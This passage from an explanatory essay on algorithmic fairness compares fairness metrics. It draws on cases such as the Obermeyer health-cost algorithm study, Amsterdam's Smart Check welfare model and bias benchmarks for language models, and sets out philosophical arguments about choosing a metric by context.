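The difference ranks the three models in the reverse of the order given by the ratio and the Gini coefficient. FaceLLM-8B makes few mistakes, so even its worst-served group has a low error rate, but its mistakes are less evenly spread across groups.

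On a second dataset, the model with the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.020, was wrong 49% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that can't tell faces apart gets a low coefficient because it fails every group about equally. The most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, had the highest coefficient, 0.293.

Even Gini coefficients from two papers may not be comparable. Öztürk and colleagues leave out the factor n/(n − 1), where n is the number of groups. If all the false matches fall on one of four groups, their coefficient is 0.75, while GARBE, which includes the factor, gives 1.

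The testing company Fime and academic partners evaluated 19 fairness metrics under varied real-world conditions and found that the metrics can lead to different conclusions. According to Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree*, the right metric depends on the type of bias one is looking for, and the research includes a framework for choosing. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition systems. This weakens the case for a universal ranking score, since few fields have a clearer task or better records of the right answers.

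### Language models

A chatbot might write a cover letter, explain a diagnosis and translate a poem for the same user, and none of these tasks produces a table of correct and incorrect decisions. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Jacy Anthis and colleagues, 2024) argues that the classical definitions of fairness either don't logically extend to general-purpose language models or are infeasible to apply. There are too many combinations of users, uses and sensitive traits to test, and the training data is too large and unstructured for anyone to remove all traces of those traits.

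They recommend testing models in particular contexts instead. If a company uses a language model to screen job applications, the model makes yes-or-no decisions, and an auditor can compare selection rates or errors as usual. The argument is therefore an objection to certifying a language model as fair in general, not to measuring the fairness of a particular use.

Many tests of language models check whether the answer changes when the prompt mentions a different group. Angelina Wang and colleagues, in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), point out that the answer sometimes should change. For example, US law on compulsory military service treats men and women differently, so a model that gave both the same answer would be wrong. Their benchmark has about 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios. It gives one score for recognising differences that matter and another for drawing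 distinctions only where they are appropriate. The second score is needed because a model could do well on the first by always treating groups differently. In tests of ten models, they found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising relevant differences.

Developers' own reports have relied on narrower tests. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic published results on BBQ, a set of questions that Alicia Parrish and colleagues designed to detect stereotypes. Some questions describe two people from different groups and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is that one can't know. The bias score for these questions is

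(1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that pick a person) − 1].

Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions and picks a person in 100 of them, following the stereotype 80 times. Its score is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Another model picks a person 600 times and follows the stereotype 330 times, so its score is 0.6 × 0.1, also 0.06. The second model made six times as many unfounded guesses and about four times as many stereotyped ones, but its score is the same because its 270 guesses against the stereotype offset most of the 330 that followed it.

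## What every fairness metric leaves unexamined

Most of the metrics discussed so far start from a table like the one in the loan example, which lists what the software decided and what happened to people. By the time an auditor has such a table, somebody has chosen an outcome to predict, found records of it and decided that software should do the job. A metric that guaranteed fairness would have to rule out mistakes in these earlier choices too. The choice of outcome to predict is the easiest to check, because an auditor can sometimes compare that outcome with what it was supposed to represent.

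### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Hospitals and insurers in the US run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software assesses about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used systems. They had its inputs, scores and target, and later medical records, for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

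The software did not use race. It used insurance claims to predict each patient's health care costs for the following year, and it did this well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the scores were roughly calibrated. Cost was also the industry's usual target. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used programs, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

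Selection rates would not have exposed the problem either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those put forward automatically, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have flagged possible discrimination against white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with how ill patients were. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so software that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black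 patients are. Possible reasons for the lower spending include difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

To estimate the effect, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which real software has to predict. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on different targets, the change was smaller but still large. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

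| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets are defensible, and each model predicts the other two outcomes reasonably well. But changing the target can nearly double the share of selected patients who are Black. That change also widens the racial gap in selection rates, so a hospital that required demographic parity would have had to reject the improvement.

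The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to test a prediction target that combined health with cost. With this target, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

A hospital needs to know who would benefit most from the programme, and even illness is only a stand-in for that. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients would benefit most. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that some mismatch of this kind is nearly always present. Employers, for example, want good workers but have only sales figures or customer ratings to judge them by. Predicting the right outcome may not be enough either. A student likely to drop out because of poor grades might benefit from tutoring, but one about to move to another city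 would not.

### Real qualities and recorded ones

The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian describe the problem more generally by distinguishing the qualities that matter to a decision from the recorded features that stand for them. A college may want determined applicants who will fulfil their potential, but it has only their survey answers and, later, their grades. Both the inputs to a prediction and the outcome it is tested against can therefore be distorted. Friedler and colleagues call this distortion structural bias when it differs between groups.

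If nobody can observe the real quality, one has to make an assumption about it. One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the records preserve the relevant differences between people. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have the same real qualities, so any difference between them in the records comes from how the records were made. Someone might also adopt the second assumption as a policy, because they think people shouldn't lose out for differences they couldn't control.

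Suppose the lender in the loan example records every late payer as a defaulter. Of the 60 people in group B who score 0.2 and would be recorded as defaulters, 15 would repay in full, but a few weeks late because their employers pay them irregularly. Nobody in group A has this problem.

| | Group A | Group B in the lender's records | Group B if late payers count as repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 35% | 50% |
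| Share who would repay among those scoring 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Creditworthy people who get a loan | 80% | 57% | 40% |

People in group B who score 0.2 are twice as likely to repay as people in group A with the same score, but an auditor with only the lender's records would conclude that the scores are calibrated. Equalising the recorded error rates would still leave group B at a disadvantage. Under the lottery described earlier, about 61% of creditworthy people in group A would get a loan, but only 45% of those in group B.

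Demographic parity and accuracy-based metrics therefore rest on opposite assumptions. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, which make most sense if the groups really are equal, as they are when late payers count as repaying. Equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration assume the recorded outcomes are correct. If they are, equal selection rates mean turning away creditworthy people or lending to people who will default. But accuracy-based metrics test predictions against those records, so any distortion in the records also distorts the test. The lender's data would look the same whether the records were right or wrong, so no metric calculated from them can show which assumption is correct.

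However, these assumptions don't cover every case. In the health study, the cost records were misleading and the groups were also unequal, with Black patients averaging 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.2. Trusting the records hid some of this difference. Requiring equal selection rates would have removed even more Black patients from the programme, but a better measure of illness helped.

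### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Sometimes there is no better measure, because the recorded outcome is an official's judgement. Amsterdam faced this problem with Smart Check, software for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city had reason to be careful because a national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

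According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. It did not reject anyone, but an investigation could involve handing over bank statements or an unannounced home visit.

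*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, compares four metrics for the first version of the model. Lighthouse wrote the tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
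| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harsher on Dutch applicants as measured by the false discovery rate (1 minus precision), but harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the other three metrics. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

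Two groups can have the same false positive share, the metric the city chose, but different false positive rates. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group with nothing to investigate. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, the two groups would have been equal by its metric. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, it would still have wrongly flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants.

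These figures also depend on the investigators' judgement, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If an investigator wrongly found fault with a migrant's application, the model's flag would appear correct in the data.

### What reweighting changed

The city first tested the model on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen metric, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city made the same comparison for its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

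The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among applications not worth investigating, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion, and the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal.

Other results got worse. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not tested for bias against parents. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, similarly says that software required to select equal numbers of men and women can do so in countless ways, many of which may have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equal numbers.

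The city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. But in a 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications, the bias reversed. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than before, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city ended the pilot that November.

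Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low and that the city could have fixed the excess of investigations by raising it. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, the 3.3-point gap would have had a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

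Passing the chosen metric in testing did not guarantee passing it in use, but calculating the same metric on live applications gave the city a reason to stop.

### Why welfare recipients rejected it

The city had consulted its Participation Council, a group of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. The city dropped age and some other variables in response to the council's feedback, but after three meetings the council still opposed the project. In March 2022, before the reweighting, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It also called the experiment disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

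Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said that the risk of discrimination was one of the reasons for opposing it, so a good fairness result was relevant. But it couldn't have answered the objection about proportion. The city's metric measures only how evenly the burden is spread across groups, so a model that wrongly flags 15% of every group satisfies it just as well as one that wrongly flags 1%.

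Some critics thought the city was working on the wrong problem. Welfare recipients complained that benefits hadn't kept up with the cost of living and that officials distrusted them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

In defense of Smart Check, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, told the Pulitzer Center that ending the pilot was also a decision, because the city went back to caseworkers it knew were biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. This is a good argument for correcting the caseworkers too, but it doesn't show that Smart Check was better, since in live use it was biased in the same direction. It also doesn't address van der Vliet's statement that the council had always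 considered the existing process discriminatory.

### Whether algorithmic fairness is a category error

The computer scientist Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that such disputes show the question itself is mistaken. A category error is treating one kind of thing as another, such as asking what colour a number is. In Narayanan's view, metrics describe the statistics of a piece of software, while fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution, the people it decides about and the society around them.

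If ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they haven't committed, or to scores that defendants can't understand or challenge. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that making such tools fairer doesn't stop them from infringing the right to be treated as an individual.

A court could also apply the same threshold to everyone and set it far too low. Narayanan cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that the researchers concluded no existing tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention.

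Another problem is that the tool may not work. Narayanan points out that companies selling hiring software advertise bias audits, but he is not aware of any that have allowed independent tests of whether their scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, which assesses applicants on video, found that it scored the same video much higher when they added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face. A tool that scored applicants at random would pass tests of demographic parity and equalised odds, but applicants would still have to perform for a tool whose scores were unrelated to their ability to do the job.

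Employers mostly use algorithmic hiring tools to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build the tools. An audit of a single tool can't detect this inequality, because everyone the tool assesses is applying for the same kind of job.

Fairness metrics also leave out the chance to appeal. Two welfare agencies that wrongly accuse the same share of every group could get the same fairness score, even if one corrected its mistakes within a week and the other pursued people for years. Narayanan thinks organisations resist appeals because handling them requires staff, and saving on staff is often why they bought the software.

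The effect of a score also depends on who uses it. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities did. An auditor who examined only the scores would have missed this. In the health study, by contrast, doctors could have corrected the software but hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

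Finally, some disputes are political. In 2016, Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose which neighbourhoods got free same-day delivery. An investigation found that Black residents had less than half the chance white residents had of living in one of these areas. Researchers could define a fairness metric to support almost any view of how large a gap Amazon should allow. Narayanan argues that the public should settle how far a company must make up for past injustice, because people will resist a standard they don't accept, however good the philosophical case for it.

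Wang, Narayanan and colleagues examined eight systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions, including tools for hiring, lending and child welfare. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven shortcomings in all eight. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a tool is not harmful before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove that it is.

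### Replies to the argument

Narayanan accepts that fairness metrics have led to repairs and gives three examples that support this to varying degrees: Facebook changed how it targets adverts, Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool that was biased against women, and British police altered a tool that flagged too many people from poor areas. Public scrutiny and legal pressure made these changes possible, but somebody had to find the disparities first. Narayanan thinks such successes are rare, but bases this judgement on well-known cases rather than a systematic count. Narayanan also accepts that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

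The health study fits the argument less well. Obermeyer and colleagues found the unfairness by checking calibration, a standard fairness metric, with illness as the outcome instead of cost. They had to know what the programme was for, but they did not need a model of the entire health system. This suggests that it makes sense to ask whether an algorithm is fair, although its statistics alone are not enough to answer the question. The example is consistent with Narayanan's more modest claim that a metric can at best warn of discrimination.

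Lazar and Stone (2023) disagree more directly in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, arguing that a predictive model can be unjust regardless of the decisions people base on it. Societies tend to treat advantaged people as the normal case and design everything from sensors to medical research around them. A model that works worse for disadvantaged people continues this pattern. They hold that a model is just only if any improvement in its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups would disproportionately reduce its performance for advantaged ones.

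Suppose the lender could buy records that would make its predictions much better for group B, which is systematically disadvantaged, and only slightly worse for group A. Under this principle, its current model is unjust even if the lender never uses the scores. If no such records exist and group B just has more borderline applicants, the case against the model is much weaker. Lazar and Stone therefore agree with Hedden that the coin reader does no injustice, but they think such abstract examples can leave out what makes real predictions unjust, such as a history of oppression.

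One reason Lazar and Stone judge models separately from decisions is that engineers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. Lazar and Stone would leave decisions to people with the authority to make them and have engineers test performance across a range of reasonable thresholds. Narayanan also wants the public to settle political questions, and Lazar and Stone accept that the justice of outcomes and procedures matters more than that of predictions. The remaining disagreement is whether a model can be unjust in itself.

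The principle is a proposed necessary condition, so a model could satisfy it and still be part of an unfair system. It is also not a metric, because an auditor can't tell from a model's errors whether a better model was possible, and somebody has to decide what counts as a disproportionate loss. A model's performance also depends on which outcome it is judged on. The health software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor would have to judge it by how well it identified illness to find it unjust.

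## The argument for choosing the standard by context

Even if no metric is right for every decision, there might still be a right one for each kind of decision. Many researchers take this view, and their argument has three premises:

1. Each fairness metric measures a particular wrong. A gap in false positive rates, for example, can mean that innocent people in one group face false accusations more often than innocent people in another.
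2. Which wrong matters most depends on the decision.
3. When metrics conflict, the one that measures the most serious wrong should take priority.

If the most serious wrong differs between decisions, and different metrics measure these wrongs, then no metric comes first in every decision.

People who think fairness requires only calibration will reject the first premise, because they deny that a gap in error rates by itself wrongs anyone. The conclusion rules out only a metric that always takes priority. Some weak condition could still be necessary for every fair system, and courts could still begin every case with the same statistic.

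### The loan example as three decisions

The counts in the loan example could also describe a welfare agency that investigates everyone whose claim has an estimated 0.8 chance of being fraudulent, or a school that offers free tutoring to every student with an estimated 0.8 chance of failing without help. Group A would then have 50 people who committed fraud, or 50 students who would fail without help, and group B would have 35.

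| Decision | Who has the strongest complaint | Metric | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Creditworthy people who don't get one | False negative rate | 20% | 43% |
| Fraud investigation | Innocent people under investigation | False positive rate | 20% | 7.7% |
| Tutoring that helps only students who would fail | Students who would fail and don't get it | False negative rate | 20% | 43% |
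| Tutoring that helps everyone equally | Anyone without a place | Selection rate | 50% | 25% |

Creditworthy people who are refused a loan lose something they would have used well. People who would default have less to complain about if refused, since a loan might have harmed them. Equal opportunity therefore fits lending best, and group B is worse off.

Group A is worse off in the fraud investigation, although the counts are the same. The agency investigates 10 of the 50 innocent people in group A and only 5 of the 65 in group B. It also catches more of the fraudsters in group A, but they have little basis for objecting that other fraudsters weren't caught.

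The right metric for tutoring depends on what tutoring does. If it only helps students who would otherwise fail, the school should check how many of those students miss out. If every student would gain equally and has an equal claim to tutoring, the school should compare selection rates.

These examples support the argument less than they first seem to. Equalised odds covers both kinds of error, so it would be enough for the first three rows. It fits the last row less well, because equal selection rates conflict with equalised odds when base rates differ. It also fits less well in cases where people use scores to make their own choices, such as the film website described earlier, because calibration matters more there.

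### Equal prospects for equally deserving people

The tutoring example suggests that the choice of metric depends on who benefits and who has a claim to the benefit. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, turn this idea into a general principle. Equally deserving people should have the same prospects, whichever group they belong to:

E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j), for all groups g and g′ and every value j.

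U is how much a person gains or loses, and E(U) is the average of U. J is whatever justifies giving some people more than others, such as need or effort. G is a socially important group, such as a race or sex, so the randomly assigned rooms in Hedden's coin example don't count. Different choices of U and J lead to different metrics.

| What benefits or harms people (U) | What justifies unequal treatment (J) | Metric |
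|---|---|---|
| The decision | The actual outcome | Equalised odds |
| The actual outcome | The decision | Equal precision and equal negative predictive value |
| The decision | Nothing | Demographic parity |

Loi and colleagues prove the first two results, and the third follows from the same formula if everyone is equally deserving.

They illustrate the conflict with an algorithm that grades exam papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. In both groups, two-thirds of the A grades and two-thirds of the B grades are correct. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhist students whose papers deserve an A get one, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslim students. If the grade is the benefit and the quality of the paper justifies it, the principle requires equalised odds, which the algorithm badly violates.

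Their example for the second row is a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and advises people to race only if a fatal crash is unlikely. Suppose that survival is all that matters, and that people who race on the company's advice have a stronger claim to survive than people who ignore its warning. Men and women who received the same advice should then be equally likely to survive. Loi and colleagues admit that this moral view is unusual, partly because it ignores the enjoyment of racing. The case for equalised odds is easier to accept.

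The principle may also require none of the usual metrics. In the fraud example, suppose an investigation does 2.6 times as much harm to an innocent person in group B, perhaps because group B's employers are quicker to dismiss suspects. The average harm to innocent people is then the same in both groups, because 7.7% × 2.6 = 20%. The principle would therefore require false positive rates to be unequal, as they are here.

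Under this theory, context determines what U and J are, but the requirement of equal prospects never changes. This principle isn't a metric, because an auditor can't calculate anything until someone decides who deserves what, and Loi and colleagues leave that decision to other theories of justice. They also present the principle only as a necessary condition. A lottery for tutoring would satisfy it even if most places went to students who didn't need them.

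Following the principle can also have odd results. The lottery that gave the lender equal error rates would give the school equal error rates too, but among students without tutoring, 32% in group A would fail, compared with 20% in group B. Loi and colleagues accept a similar result in their own example, in which a city gives families cash to keep children in school. They reply that every option in such cases is somewhat counterintuitive.

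### Separating predictions from allocations

In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) suggests that the search for one metric has failed because it combines two problems. Software makes a prediction, then a rule turns the prediction into a decision. Predictions are unfair if they are biased against a group. Decisions, or allocations, can be unfair even if every prediction is correct, so Beigang tests the decision rule by assuming perfect predictions and asking whether the right people would get the benefit or burden.

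In one of Beigang's examples, software predicts from neighbourhood alone whether eight people with criminal records will reoffend. Two of the four white people and two of the four non-white people reoffend. Among those who don't reoffend, the average predicted risk is 0.2 for white people and 0.5 for non-white people, so the predictions are biased by the standard of equalised odds. The authorities closely monitor anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.7. With perfect predictions, this rule would lead them to monitor exactly the people who reoffend, which Beigang assumes is just. The authorities should therefore improve the predictions and keep the rule.

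In the other example, a university admits applicants whom it expects to get good grades, and its yes-or-no forecasts are all correct. It admits two of the four applicants without dyslexia and one of the four with it. Anyone who thinks dyslexia shouldn't affect admission will object, and better predictions wouldn't help. Beigang suggests a different cut-off for applicants with dyslexia. Here that would mean admitting someone who won't get good grades, unless the university also changes how it teaches or assesses them.

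Beigang uses the distinction between predictions and allocations to respond to the objection that a perfect predictor can violate demographic parity. On this view, demographic parity was only plausible as a test of allocations. The reply doesn't justify demographic parity in lending, because satisfying it would still require a lender with perfect predictions to refuse creditworthy people or lend to people who will default. But Beigang thinks different goods call for different principles, so equal rates could be right for some goods and wrong for loans.

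A single standard for predictions might still exist. Beigang uses equalised odds in both examples but doesn't argue that it is the right standard in general. Calibration is also a metric for predictions, so separating the two problems doesn't resolve the conflict between it and equalised odds.

### Metrics as evidence

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that satisfying a metric is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, even within one context. A violation is evidence of unfairness, much as fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt. But an unfair algorithm can satisfy a metric, just as a murderer can wear gloves, and a fair algorithm can violate one, just as an innocent person's fingerprints may be on a weapon someone stole from them.

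Suppose a city uses software to decide which houses need lead paint removed, and Black homeowners are more likely than white homeowners to have lead paint. Missing a house could poison a child, and removing the paint is cheap, so the city gives every house the highest score. Nobody has a reasonable complaint about this, even though it violates both calibration and base rate tracking. It violates calibration because the same score corresponds to a higher chance of lead for Black homeowners than for white ones, and it violates base rate tracking because the two groups have equal average scores despite their different base rates.

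A gap in false positive rates can also stop seeming unfair if the label brings a benefit instead of a burden. In an example that Fleisher takes from Clinton Castro, men who won't commit a violent offence are more likely than women who won't to be labelled "high risk", but the label leads to free anger management counselling instead of jail.

A gap in error rates is weaker evidence of unfairness when fair systems often show the same gap. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a lender is unfair, and 90% of unfair lenders have a gap. If only 10% of fair lenders have one, finding a gap raises the chance of unfairness to 90%. But if 60% of fair lenders have one, because base rates differ between groups, the chance rises only to 60%. The auditor therefore needs to know the context to interpret the metric.

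Treating metrics as evidence also explains why they can be useful for audits but harmful as targets. A court could equalise false positive rates by giving white defendants higher risk scores, but this wouldn't help any Black defendant. Fleisher compares this to managing the news, because it removes the evidence of unfairness but leaves the cause in place. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan also treat gaps in error rates as a reason to investigate. Fleisher thinks they could also be read as saying that different metrics are necessary in different contexts.

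Fleisher rejects that view because it is easy to find exceptions within a context. Loi and colleagues think equalised odds is necessary when a city gives out cash to keep children in school. Fleisher imagines a city that gives more cash to Black children to redress past injustice. Error rates would differ, but Fleisher considers the programme fair. Loi and colleagues could reply that past injustice gives these children a stronger claim, which changes J and therefore the metric. Fleisher thinks that dividing contexts so finely is ad hoc.

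Another of Fleisher's examples, in which the city gives the cash to every child, doesn't work. The true positive and false positive rates would both be 100% in each group, so the city would satisfy equalised odds.

The two views usually lead to similar advice, since both use context to choose a metric. They differ when a system violates that metric. If the metric is necessary for fairness in that context, the system is unfair, but if it is only evidence, the organisation can still explain the gap. Treating the metric as evidence is closer to how courts treat statistics.

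### Whether a metric preserves existing inequality

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed another way to choose a metric. They call a metric bias preserving if software that perfectly predicted the recorded outcomes would always satisfy it, because software can then pass by reproducing any inequality in the records. They call all other metrics bias transforming.

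A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity, so both metrics are bias preserving. A perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ, so that metric is bias transforming. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. They therefore recommend bias-transforming metrics, including conditional demographic disparity, and want organisations to justify any use of bias-preserving ones.

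The test is clear and easy to apply, but its labels can mislead. A tool that diagnoses a disease should preserve real differences between groups in how common the disease is. A bias-transforming metric can also make things worse. In the health study, equal selection rates would have removed Black patients from a programme they needed more than other patients did.

Equalised odds preserves inequality in whichever outcome the auditor chooses, such as cost or illness in the health study. The test is therefore most useful as a prompt to ask whether the records reflect an injustice that the decision shouldn't repeat.

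### Decision trees

Some researchers have turned this kind of reasoning into decision trees. The Fairness Tree, from the developers of the Aequitas toolkit, starts with whether the user cares more about who gets selected or about mistakes. Users who care more about selection choose between equal numbers and equal rates. Users who care more about mistakes decide whether the intervention is punitive, like a fraud investigation, or assistive, like tutoring. The tree leads to metrics based on false positives for punitive interventions, and mostly to metrics based on false negatives for assistive ones.

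The tree has an exception for programmes that can reach only a small share of the people who need help. If a school can tutor 4% of struggling students in one group and 2% in another, the false negative rates are 96% and 98%, and their ratio is close to 1. The tree's recommended metric is therefore the share of those in need who get help, which differs by a factor of two.

The Fairness Compass, which Boris Ruf and Marcin Detyniecki published in 2021, covers more questions, including whether base rates differ and whether there are reliable records of the outcome.

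Amsterdam's Smart Check shows what such a tree can and can't settle. The city wanted to avoid needless investigations of welfare applicants, so its concern was mistakes, and an investigation is punitive. The last step in the Fairness Tree is to decide whose treatment matters most:

- If it is everyone, the city should compare the share of all applicants whom it wrongly flags.
- If it is the people whom the city flags, it should compare the share of them whom it flags wrongly, the only one of these three metrics by which Dutch applicants were worse off.
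- If it is people with nothing to investigate, the city should compare false positive rates.

Amsterdam chose the first of these metrics. The third seems better, because a needless investigation burdens the person investigated, and that person's chance of facing one shouldn't depend on how many others in their group have made mistakes. But the tree can't show that the city was wrong, because it only narrows dozens of metrics to three and leaves the user to answer the hardest moral question. If the city distrusted its investigators' judgements, it would have reason to return to the start of the tree and compare selection rates, because all three metrics rely on those judgements.

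### What people choose when asked

One could also ask the public. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested which metric best matched people's judgements about predicting crime and skin cancer. They recruited 100 online workers for each scenario. In each test, participants saw the true outcomes for ten people and the predictions of two equally accurate imaginary algorithms, and chose the one they considered more discriminatory. A program used each participant's answers to select their next test, so 20 tests were enough to identify the metric closest to that person's choices. In simulations, randomly selected tests required at least 600 to do the same.

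The researchers had expected people to favour equal false positive or false negative rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. But demographic parity best matched participants' views in both scenarios, even when the researchers explained the alternatives and did the calculations for them. If people think the same metric is right for two such different decisions, that counts somewhat against choosing by context.

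But participants' choices could match only the metrics the researchers included. The main experiment compared demographic parity with equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates. A separate experiment included false positive rates, the focus of the COMPAS dispute, but left out demographic parity.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *I think this is fair*. They recruited 30 people without AI expertise, mostly young adults, for individual sessions of nearly two hours. They analysed the answers of the 26 who judged fairness by the system's outcomes and left out the four who focused on what information it should use. Participants examined a model that rated people's credit as good or bad, and chose the traits they wanted to protect, such as age or gender. After reading explanations of eight metrics, they picked one for each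 trait, and could also define their own.

| Metric | Times chosen, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| Participants' own definitions, mostly combinations | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency (similar people get the same result) | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Only six of the 26 participants used the same metric or combination of metrics for every trait. One participant chose four traits and used a different metric for each. Participants also set strict limits on deviation. For age, those who chose counterfactual fairness accepted an average deviation of 6%, while the four-fifths rule allows 20%.

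This study's version of counterfactual fairness changes one trait and keeps everything else about the person the same. It is much simpler than the version Kusner and colleagues proposed, which also changes everything the trait causes. The result therefore shows support for ignoring irrelevant traits, but not necessarily for correcting the effects of past discrimination.

Participants changed metrics between traits, but they all considered the same credit decision, so the study also doesn't show that people change metrics between decisions. It is better evidence against using one metric for every protected group than for using different metrics in lending and criminal justice.

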